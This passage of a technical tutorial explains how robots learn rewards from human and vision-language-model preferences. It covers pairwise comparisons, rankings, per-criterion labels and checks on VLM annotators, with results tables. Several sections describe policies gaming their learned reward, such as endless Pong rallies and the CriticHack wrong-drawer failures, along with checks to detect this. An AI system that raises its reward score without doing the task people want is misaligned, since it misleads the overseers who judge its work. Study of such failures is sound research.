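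| Model | LunarLander | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | −8.23 | −5.21 |
| Two rewards | −5.91 | −4.70 |

Guessing among the 720 possible orders would score about −6.58, assuming natural logarithms. On LunarLander, the single-reward model therefore did worse than guessing, and the two-reward model did only somewhat better. The difference between the models was significant on LunarLander but not on Fetch. The single-reward model used only the clip that people ranked first in each query, so the test does not show how the two-reward mixture would compare with a single Plackett-Luce model fitted to the full rankings.

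The user also has to choose how many groups the program looks for. In a simulation with five true groups, it did best when set to five or seven, and only a setting of one was significantly worse. The rankings in that test had six clips, for which the formula guarantees only two groups, so the method can work beyond its guarantee. Groups may be harder to define with real people, because the same person can prefer a cautious robot on one day and a fast one on another.

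### Comparing clips on one criterion at a time

Another approach is to ask annotators which qualities they are judging. Two annotators may disagree about which run is better but agree that one was faster and the other more careful. Their disagreement is then about how much speed and care matter, which a single overall choice would not reveal.

In Freeform Preference Learning, Torne and colleagues let annotators compare two complete runs on several criteria stated in words, such as "speed" or "quality of plating". For each criterion, the annotator picks the better run or calls them equal. The reward model takes a video and the name of a criterion, and scores the video on it. It learns from the annotators' answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving out ties. Because it starts from a pretrained vision-language model, it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing.

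The toast task shows why this can help. In one run, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People may struggle to say which run is better overall, but they can easily say which is more hygienic and which plates the toast better. Annotators compared 295 pairs of runs on this task and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair. They used 41 names for their criteria, which the researchers grouped into six topics.

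Torne and colleagues tested the freeform method on four tasks with a real robot arm, giving each method 20 attempts per task. Two baselines learned from overall preferences. One used the same number of pairs as the freeform method, and the other used several times as many to make up for having only one label per pair. A third baseline used no preferences and imitated the original demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts.

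| Success rate | Freeform criteria | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task favours the freeform method, because the target bowl changes and an overall preference cannot specify which bowl to use. Without that task, the freeform method still averages 73%, compared with 39% for overall preferences with more pairs. In a simulated task of putting two objects away in the right order, the freeform method's success rate was 84%, compared with 79% for overall preferences, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

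Annotators gave each label about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, because they watched a pair once and answered several questions about it. Each pair still took longer, and at five labels per pair an annotator would spend about 2.7 times as long as on a single overall choice. An annotator who misses part of the video can also get several of the labels wrong at once, so five labels for one pair are less informative than five answers about separate pairs.

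Although the method is called "freeform", annotators wrote their own criteria for only one of the four real tasks, the toast. The researchers chose the criteria in advance for the other three, including the shorts and the table. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using separate criteria than for letting people invent them. Torne and colleagues measured the robot's performance but not whether annotators agreed more often, so the study does not show how much disagreement the criteria resolved. The method also needs criteria that people can name, and someone may rank one movement higher because it looks more natural without being able to say what makes it better.

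## Training the robot on the learned reward

Once the program has fitted a reward model, it can score every step the robot takes without asking anyone. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses those scores as it would use a hand-written reward:

1. The robot acts, and the program stores each step: the state, the action and the state that followed.
2. The reward model gives each step a number, and the program normalises the numbers.
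3. The algorithm estimates the return that each action leads to, and makes the actions with higher estimates more likely.

Normalising means shifting and scaling the scores so that they have an average of 0 and a fixed standard deviation. Christiano and colleagues do this because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Suppose mug clips A and B have eight steps in total, and a reward model gives each step a score of 0.5, except the step where the glass falls, which gets −0.5. After normalising to a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary steps score 0.38 and the step where the glass falls scores −2.65. If the model had added 10 to every step, the normalised scores would be the same.

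This shift is only safe if all runs have the same length. Otherwise, a robot whose remaining steps would earn below-average reward can raise its return by falling over and ending the run. Christiano and colleagues let runs continue after a fall and used a penalty instead, but for a different reason. Ending a run early would have given the robot information about the task that did not come from people.

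The third step matters because the cause of an event often comes before the event itself. The glass falls because the arm swung too wide a moment earlier. The algorithm learns a value Q for each action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the return the robot can expect from the next state. A low reward for the falling glass lowers V just before the fall, which lowers the value of the swing.

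### Rescoring old experience

In online training, the reward model keeps changing while the robot learns. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn from the latest runs and then discard them, because this works better when the reward changes. But these algorithms need a lot of new experience.

Other algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them many times, but the stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model. If annotators have since taught the model that a crushing grip is bad, the buffer still contains crushing grips with high rewards.

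*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rescores the whole buffer every time the reward model changes, so the stored rewards match the current model. This takes some computation but no new answers from annotators and no new robot motion. Before the first query, the robot also explores with a temporary reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so annotators see varied behaviour instead of random twitching, which is hard to judge. The more recent *Residual Reward Models* also rescores the buffer after each update, but it skips the exploration phase and adds a reward that the designer fixes in advance.

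### Training from a fixed dataset

A robot that learns by trial and error can break things, so many researchers train offline, on behaviour they have already recorded. *PrefMoE* (2026) takes the usual approach of fitting a reward model to human preferences, using it to score every step in the dataset, and training a policy on those scores with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). Each reward model scores the data only once, because it doesn't change afterwards.

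IQL is designed to avoid using value estimates for actions that are not in the dataset. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may overestimate the value of such an action and choose it, and with a fixed dataset, no new experience would correct the mistake. Staying close to the data also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model, but it limits how far the robot can improve on the recorded behaviour.

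### When the policy exploits the reward model

A policy can exploit a reward model that nobody updates, as the endless rallies in Pong showed. The remedy is to ask annotators about clips from the current policy, refit the model and use it to rescore the replay buffer.

If the predicted return keeps rising but annotators choose the new clips over older ones only half the time, the policy is exploiting the reward model by raising its score without producing behaviour that people prefer. The program should score both sets with the same version of the model and the same normalisation, because normalising each set separately would make both average 0 and hide the rise.

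Exploitation can also occur while the robot improves at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a general reward model for robot videos. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, only success rose clearly. Tests of the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per row, showed the same pattern.

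| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other objects reset | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. It gave successful runs an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. In the ideal case, the new probability of a run is then

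new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If every run scored exactly the average for its outcome, β = 0.5 would raise success from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the low-scoring failures would become less common. The actual results were close to these estimates.

The usual accuracy test misses the problem for the same reason. Robometer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognise. It ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

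Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a check to run before training. A person or a simulator labels the outcomes of a few hundred runs by the starting policy, and the reward model scores them. If a kind of failure scores above the average of the runs it could replace, training will probably make it more common. This prediction was correct in all nine studies, though the researchers made only seven of the predictions before training. On a block-stacking task, they correctly identified which of three arrangements would lead the robot to learn to stack the wrong block. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 20% to 69%.

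The last row of the table shows the fix. After each simulated run, the program returns every object not named in the instruction to its original place, renders the video again and scores that version, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. The method needs a simulator during training and works only if the task never involves moving the other objects.

### Fitting the policy without a reward model

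*Contrastive Preference Learning* does without reinforcement learning by putting the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the step rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. A clip's score is then

score(clip) = Σₜ γᵗ × α × ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and α sets the scale.

Suppose α and γ are both 1 and each clip has two steps. The current policy would take the actions in clip A with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those in clip B with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. The products are 0.30 and 0.06, so the predicted odds that the annotator prefers A are 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. If the annotator chooses A, training makes the actions in A more likely and those in B less likely.

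The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the method has no arbitrary constant to remove. But more than one policy may still fit the annotators' answers. Suppose annotators choose each of two actions equally often, and no clip shows a third. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits the answers exactly as well as one that gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. The researchers therefore start by imitating the recorded behaviour, and they give the rejected clip's score less weight, which favours actions that appear in the data.

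In simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images and computer-generated labels, the method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning. It trained 1.6 times as fast and used about a quarter as many parameters. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) later used the method with labels from a vision-language model.

Omitting the reward model is simpler, but the program then cannot score new, unlabelled experience, so the robot cannot practise between rounds of questions. There is also no predicted return to compare with people's judgements.

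### What a ranking changes

When people rank clips instead of comparing pairs, the program either fits the reward model with the Plackett-Luce loss or breaks the ranking into pairs. Training the robot then works the same way as it does with pairwise comparisons, because the reward model still gives the reinforcement learning algorithm one number for each step.

In a direct method, the ranking goes straight into the policy's loss. If the example has a third clip, C, whose actions have a combined probability of 0.04, the chance of the order A, B, C is

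0.30 / (0.30 + 0.06 + 0.04) × 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45

*Contrastive Preference Learning* tested labels for every possible pair of clips, which amounts to ranking them all. With these labels, its method beat the reinforcement learning baselines on five of six tasks. A program supplied the labels, so the result does not show whether labelling every pair would be worth an annotator's time.

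### HALO: yes-or-no answers become a ranking

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, used the Plackett-Luce loss to teach a real wheeled robot to find its way past people and obstacles. Nobody ranked anything. Annotators looked at the view from a robot's camera, along with the action that its human driver had taken, and answered five yes-or-no questions:

- Can the robot turn left?
- Can it turn right?
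- Can it slow down?
- Can it speed up?
- Is it in immediate danger or behaving badly?

Annotators could keep the same answers from frame to frame until the scene changed, which made it practical to label about 107,000 frames from an existing dataset. That dataset contained almost only good driving, so the researchers added about 33,000 frames of their own, mostly from short runs that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour.

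The program then built a ranking for each frame:

1. It took the driver's action as the reference. If the annotator had reported danger, it used a corrected action instead, usually slower and with a sharp turn.
2. It listed 25 possible actions around the reference, combining five speeds with five rates of turning.
3. It gave each action a score that fell with its distance from the reference. The yes-or-no answers set how steeply the score fell.
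4. It sorted the actions by score.

The score for a speed v is proportional to exp(−|v − v*| / τ), where v* is the reference speed. A smaller τ makes the score fall more steeply as v moves away from v*. The program calculates a score for turning in the same way, multiplies the two scores, and then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the answers. In dangerous scenes this factor is negative. Taken literally, that would rank the reference action last, but the researchers state that it always ranks first.

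The reward model takes the camera image and a proposed action, and marks the robot's expected path on the image. Its main loss is the negative log-likelihood of the whole ranking under the Plackett-Luce model. Extra terms keep the rewards small, separate the rewards of dissimilar actions and penalise large errors in the predicted scores.

HALO's ranking of 25 actions implies 300 preference pairs and could convey up to 84 bits of information, but an annotator's five yes-or-no answers convey at most 5. Most of the order therefore comes from the driver's action and the assumption that similar actions are about equally good. This saves annotators a lot of work, but 300 pairs from HALO contain far less human judgement than 300 comparisons made directly by people.

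The researchers replaced the obstacle term in a hand-written reward with the learned reward, and kept the terms for reaching the goal and facing the right way. They trained policies offline with two algorithms, IQL and TD3-BC, the second of which combines reward maximisation with imitation. They also added the learned reward to a conventional planner, DWA. They tested each method 10 times in each of three places, but VANP, an earlier camera-based method, has no result for the hallway.

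| Runs that reached the goal without a collision | Crosswalk | Low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, IQL | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| HALO reward, TD3-BC | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| HALO reward, DWA planner | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Hand-written reward, IQL (with laser scanner) | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| DWA planner alone (with laser scanner) | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| VANP | 60% | 60% | – |

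In the clearest comparison, both policies were trained with IQL. The policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 25 of 30 runs and the one trained on the hand-written reward in 6, even though the hand-written reward used a laser scanner. The ordinary planner tied with the best HALO policy at the crosswalk and beat it in low light, but failed in the hallway, where its laser scanner could not detect the glass.

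Seneviratne and colleagues report a 33.3% improvement in success, a 12.9% shorter path and a 26.6% smaller distance from a human driver's path. These figures match the comparison with VANP at the crosswalk, where their method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and VANP in 6. They combine results from two systems, with success and path length from the IQL policy and distance from the planner with the HALO reward.

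The robot still sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned into it once the obstacle was out of view, and it misjudged its own width. The study supports learning a reward from easily collected human answers, but it did not test pairwise labels or human rankings, so it does not show that rankings work better than pairs.

### PAWS: weighting whole segments

Reward models learn from totals, but reinforcement learning uses the score of each step. Mug clip B has a return of 1 whether its four steps score 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 or 0.25 each. A comparison cannot tell these apart, yet they teach the robot different things. *PAWS* avoids the problem by using only the total. It works offline in three stages:

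1. It fits an advantage function, A, to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. It adds up the advantages in each segment and gives the segment a weight of exp(A / λ).
3. It trains the policy to imitate all the segments, with more influence for those with larger weights.

The number λ controls how selective the policy is. The researchers set it through the effective number of segments, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a segment's weight. If the four mug clips had total advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1, λ = 1 would give an effective number of 2.1, and λ = 2 would give 3.1. With a small λ, the policy copies only the best clips, which is risky when there are few labels.

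In simulation, a program labelled segments from four policies of different skill. The table shows average success over ten robot-arm tasks.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Learned reward with IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
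| PAWS, Transformer network | 51.6% | 78.2% |

PAWS was barely ahead of the best alternative with 50 comparisons and more clearly ahead with 500. Contrastive preference learning did worse than imitation with 50. When the researchers weighted single steps instead of segments, success with 500 comparisons fell to 67% for the simple network and 63% for the Transformer, so most of the gain came from using segments.

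Ten people outside the research team then labelled two of the tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. Each person compared 50 pairs of videos per task, shown side by side, and could not declare a tie. Each of the ten training runs used one person's answers.

| Method | Button | Door |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| Learned reward with IQL | 53.2% | 64.0% |
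| Preference Transformer | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| PAWS, simple network | 56.2% | 86.0% |
| PAWS, Transformer network | 57.2% | 82.2% |

On the door task, the simple version significantly outperformed every alternative, though its lead over the Preference Transformer was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. On the button task, PAWS was not clearly better than the strongest alternatives. The paper's text ranks the simple version first on both tasks, but the table shows the Transformer version ahead on the button task.

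PAWS gives every step in a segment the same weight. If a segment shows the arm placing the mug neatly and knocking over a glass, the policy imitates both actions equally. The method suits data in which each segment is good or bad throughout, such as data from operators of different skill. PAWS could probably learn from rankings too, since only its first stage uses the labels, but the researchers tested it only on pairs.

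### Judging the trained robot

Training maximises the predicted return, so the predicted return cannot show whether training worked. Where possible, researchers should measure success without the reward model, for example with sensors or the simulator's record of where objects are. They should also count harmful side effects and wrong-object failures separately, since both can go unnoticed when the success rate is rising.

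Even true success is only an indirect test of the reward. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that a policy's results also depend on the learning algorithm and the control system. In HALO, the same learned reward led to 80% success at the crosswalk with one algorithm and 10% with another. To test the reward model itself, researchers can compare its ranking of new runs with a human ranking, as *Position* (2026) does with runs by real robots. The runs should include some that finish the task but do damage on the way, for example by toppling a bowl.

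Results also depend on which version of a policy a paper reports. *PAWS* smooths each method's success rate over training and reports the peak. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a team that cannot measure success would not know when the peak occurred.

People have to judge the result for behaviours such as a backflip or a graceful handover. They can do this most reliably by comparing new videos of two policies without knowing which policy produced which video. Both policies should start from the same situations, and the program should randomise which video appears on the left. The evaluators should be people who did not label the training clips, unless the aim is to satisfy one particular user, in which case that user should judge. The videos should also come from a camera angle that the training clips did not use. Otherwise, behaviour that fooled the annotators may also fool the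 evaluators.

Confirming a small difference between two policies takes many comparisons. If people prefer one policy in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate runs from about 50% to 70%, so the policies may be equally good. Training results also vary from run to run, so a fair test of two labelling formats needs several policies for each format, all trained using labels that took the same amount of time to collect.

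## Using a vision-language model as the annotator

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video with text and answers in text, so a program can send it the queries it would otherwise send to a person. A VLM does not tire, and it can rank five outcomes in one call. However, a VLM that misreads a camera angle will probably misread it in thousands of queries, whereas a person who misjudges one clip may judge the next one correctly.

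### RL-VLM-F: comparing two frames

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots without human labels. The user only describes the goal in words, such as folding a cloth diagonally.

1. The robot acts, and the program stores camera images of what happens.
2. The program draws two images at random and asks the VLM to describe them and compare how well each achieves the goal.
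3. It sends that description back to the VLM and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no discernible difference.
4. It discards the −1 answers and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. It rescores the stored experience, and the policy trains on the new rewards.

The researchers used the same prompt template for seven tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. The method did much better than asking the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1.

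Using single images removes the credit assignment problem, because each label applies to one moment, but it requires one image to be enough to judge success. An image of a mug on a shelf looks the same whether the arm set it down gently or slammed it down. An image of a gripper halfway to the shelf does not show whether it is approaching or retreating. Single images also do not show speed, smoothness or collisions that leave no trace.

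### Ranking three, four or five images

In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues tested whether a VLM should rank more than two images at a time. They used three simulated Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The VLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked images rather than videos, and no human supplied any labels.

The researchers collected rankings of three, four or five images and fitted the reward model either with the Plackett-Luce loss or by breaking each ranking into pairs. For comparison, they tested RL-VLM-F and a simpler pairwise method in which the vision-language model picks the better image in one call.

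The researchers still had to prepare the task carefully. They adjusted the camera and made the robot arm transparent so it would not block the view. They told the VLM to judge the button mainly by how much of its grey shaft was still showing. They also required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, whereas RL-VLM-F could discard an unclear pair.

Each run lasted 100,000 steps, divided into 200 rounds. The first 18 rounds were for exploration without labels, and each of the other 182 included four queries, 728 in total. RL-VLM-F needed two calls per query, or 1,456 in total. The table shows average success over five random seeds, with 20 test episodes per seed. The oracle is a reference policy, presumably trained on the simulator's own reward.

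| Method | Images per query | Preference pairs per run, at most | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 728 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one call | 2 | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rank breaking | 3 | 2,184 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rank breaking | 4 | 4,368 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rank breaking | 5 | 7,280 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Plackett-Luce | 3 | 2,184 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Plackett-Luce | 4 | 4,368 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
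| Plackett-Luce | 5 | 7,280 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Oracle | – | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The best Plackett-Luce result was 86% on the drawer task, with four images per query. This matched the oracle, but both pairwise methods scored higher.

The door task results are weak evidence that ranking helped. Plackett-Luce with five images beat the pairwise methods by 15 percentage points, but the researchers tried Plackett-Luce with three ranking sizes and the pairwise methods with only one size. The standard errors for Plackett-Luce on this task averaged about 16 points. If all three sizes were equally good and their results independent, the best would still be expected to score about 14 points above their true average by chance.

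The number of preference pairs did not reliably predict success. Ranking five images produced ten times as many pairs as ordinary comparisons, yet rank breaking with five images had the worst result on the button task, possibly because five randomly chosen images often include nearly identical ones that a forced ranking still puts in order.

The earlier conclusion that the choice of loss made no reliable difference comes from nine comparisons. Only one, on the button task with five images, was nominally significant. Plackett-Luce reached 26% and rank breaking 7% (p = 0.045), but the p-value rose to 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons.

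### One ranking per round

On the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues then used only one ranking of three images per round, or 182 calls in total. Plackett-Luce averaged 49%, with seeds ranging from 0% to 85%, and rank breaking averaged 55%, with seeds ranging from 0% to 100%.

With 182 calls, one-eighth as many as RL-VLM-F, Plackett-Luce did as well or better on two of five seeds, but its average was 43 points lower. The experiment did not include pairwise comparison with 182 calls, so it does not show whether a ranking is more useful than a pair when calls are limited.

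The choice of images seems to have mattered more. On three of the seeds, with the same number of calls and the same size of rankings, Plackett-Luce averaged 27% when the program chose images at random and 93% when it chose them from different stages of the task. Three seeds are few, but the difference is large, and it fits the earlier evidence that people also rank more easily when the options differ clearly.

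The VLMs tested in the study were also sensitive to the camera view and struggled with grasping, so the researchers chose tasks with easily visible outcomes. In preliminary tests with a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, no policy succeeded. The study provides little evidence about ranking videos, where a VLM has to compare events over time.

### Robometer: comparing whole runs

For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to compare videos instead of using a general-purpose one. The training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. In the study by Luo and colleagues, this reward model gave nearly the same scores to opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one.

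The researchers built comparisons from these data without asking people for new preferences:

- **Different outcomes.** A successful run beats a failed run of the same task, and a run with a higher progress score beats one with a lower score.
- **Different tasks.** A run that follows the instruction beats a run of another task.
- **Rewound video.** A normal recording beats a version in which part of the video plays backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

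These rules teach the model about task progress but do not capture personal taste. Rewinding also produces artificial failures. A video of a robot dropping a mug, for example, does not look like a successful lift played backwards.

Robometer takes eight frames from each of two videos so that it can't treat length as a sign of quality. A small network called the preference head then predicts which video is better. Other heads estimate progress and success at each frame of the first video. A robot learning from Robometer uses these estimates, so the comparisons affect its policy only indirectly.

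Comparing two videos together worked better than scoring each separately and combining the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. With joint comparison, the rewards ordered failed, partly successful and successful runs with a Kendall's τ of 0.64 (1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation), compared with 0.33 for separate scores.

Robometer was also tested against RL-VLM-F on six sets of robot videos that were not in its training data, with 500 comparisons of each kind per set.

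| Accuracy | RL-VLM-F | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of different quality | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Runs of different tasks | 65.1% | 97.6% |

RL-VLM-F was given only the final frame of each run and used GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for this task. The test therefore does not show how much of Robometer's lead came from having more frames and how much from training. RL-VLM-F could also answer that there was no difference, and such answers presumably counted as errors.

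Training on comparisons improved Robometer's rewards. On unfamiliar robot videos, Kendall's τ was 0.31 when the model trained only on progress, 0.54 when the researchers added comparisons and 0.64 when they also added failed runs.

The rewards were useful on real robots too. A Franka arm's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to a table rose from 20% to 85% after about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer, compared with 55% using RoboReward, a model that scores runs from 1 to 5. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each result comes from 20 test runs. The two reward models used very different amounts of training data, so the use of pairwise comparisons cannot explain the whole gap.

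Robometer was 97.6% accurate on different tasks, but it can still miss wrong actions. The two drawers it confused are harder to tell apart than two unrelated tasks. It also cannot detect contact force or an unstable grip until the effect becomes visible.

### TrustRoboReward: reconciling scores and comparisons

A VLM can contradict itself when it scores videos separately and then compares them. For example, it might give mug clip C, in which the mug tips over, a score of 3 and clip B, in which the arm knocks over a glass but places the mug upright, a score of 2. When it sees both, it might prefer B. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals in about 20% of the comparisons in its training data, which came from GPT-5 mini.

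Their method keeps the comparisons and edits the scores, because the comparisons agreed better with human judgements than the scores did. Suppose the comparisons rank the mug clips D, C, B, A from worst to best.

| | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Smallest change that fits the order | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Rounded score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The program averages neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order and repeats this until the scores never fall as the clips get better. It then rounds the results to whole numbers. "Smallest" means the smallest total squared change.

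This removes every reversal from the training data, but the two kinds of label still don't fully agree. B still ranks above C in the comparisons, while their scores are now equal.

If the comparisons give the correct order, the edited scores before rounding are at least as close to the true scores as the originals, but a wrong comparison can introduce errors into the scores. The program also cannot find an order when the comparisons form a loop. This happened in fewer than 1% of the groups, which contained at most three items each, and experts relabelled those cases.

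The edits improved the model's consistency more than its accuracy. Consistency between its scores and its comparisons rose from 64.8% with the original labels to 71.9% with the full method, while accuracy on human-labelled pairs of robot videos rose from 82.4% to 83.2%. In a separate test on 1,000 examples, the model's pairwise answers had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for its scores.

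A VLM may also favour the video that comes first. To reduce this bias, TrustRoboReward prompts the VLM to describe the second video before the first, then compare them. The paper does not report how often the answer changes when the videos are swapped. Describing the second video first could replace one order bias with another.

A more direct check is to query the VLM again with the clips swapped, as with human annotators. The program keeps the label if the VLM prefers the same clip in both orders, and otherwise discards the pair or sends it to a person. This doubles the number of calls, but testing a sample first could show whether every pair needs the check.

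### What people can hand over

VLMs are most useful when the result is visible and the criterion is easy to state, as in "Which drawer is farther open?" A person still has to choose the criterion and a camera that shows it, but the VLM can then label thousands of images.

VLMs can also help sort whole runs. In a November 2026 benchmark with 1,117 real-robot videos and 27 evaluators, Liang, Lin and colleagues compared runs of the same task. For each of the three best evaluators, the run with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a run chosen at random. This is accurate enough to find promising runs for people to inspect.

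The same evaluators were much worse at detecting lost progress. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two moments from a video, it identified 92% of the changes that brought the task closer to completion but only 36% of those that set it back. General-purpose VLMs were better at detecting dropped objects than misplaced ones. A misplaced object can look like progress unless the model checks its location against the instruction.

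People therefore need to check labels that involve wrong objects, broken conditions or progress that the robot later undoes. They also need to check whether the camera shows enough to judge the behaviour. None of the evaluators in the benchmark had a way to report insufficient evidence, and most of those that compared pairs still reported progress when the view showed nothing useful. A "can't tell" option in the prompt would help only if the VLM chose it when the video didn't show enough.

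Personal preferences are harder for a VLM to judge. It can identify which shelf holds the banana, but not which shelf a particular person prefers. If the person writes "put fruit on the middle shelf", the VLM can check the videos against that preference. When people cannot put a preference into words, they have to compare the videos themselves.

The same applies to trade-offs, such as how much extra time is worth a lower risk of breaking a glass. A VLM can answer, but its answer may reflect its training data or the wording of the prompt. The studies of Robometer, TrustRoboReward and the two image-based methods focus on completing tasks, so they provide little evidence that a VLM can learn one person's preferences.

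### Checking the VLM with a small set of human comparisons

Before training on VLM labels, a team can ask people to compare a small sample of the same clip pairs. These people should not see the VLM's answers, and the program should randomise which clip appears on each side and allow "tie" and "can't tell" as answers.

If a person compares 200 pairs and agrees with the VLM on 85% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 80% to 90%. At seven seconds per pair of short clips, the 200 comparisons take about 23 minutes. If the VLM ranks five outcomes at a time, the program can draw one random pair from each of 200 rankings and ask the person to compare those two instead of ranking all five.

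Agreement should be judged against how reliable people are. If people and the VLM make independent errors with probabilities e and v, the chance that they agree on a two-way choice is

(1 − e)(1 − v) + e × v

If people make errors on 10% of the pairs, 82% agreement between them and the VLM implies that the VLM also makes errors on 10%. Repeated human comparisons can be used to estimate the human error rate. For personal preferences, the answers should come from the person the robot will serve.

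An overall average can hide a weakness, as Robometer's did with the wrong drawer. Suppose 180 of the 200 pairs compare a success with an obvious failure, and the VLM agrees with people on 171 of them. The other 20 compare a success with a near miss, such as opening the wrong drawer, and the VLM agrees with people on only 10. Overall agreement is 90.5%, but it does no better than chance on the near misses.

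The sample should therefore include enough pairs of each important kind. Fifty near-miss comparisons would be enough to detect a serious problem, although an agreement rate of 50% would still have a confidence interval of about 36% to 64%. The team can let the VLM label the kinds of pair where it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and have people label the rest. If the team rewrites the prompt after seeing the disagreements, it needs new pairs to test the revised prompt.

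The check also has to continue during training, because a VLM that judges early failures correctly may misjudge the more polished behaviour of a later policy. The same camera angle can mislead people and the VLM into the same wrong judgement, so annotators should still check some high-scoring clips against another view or a sensor reading.
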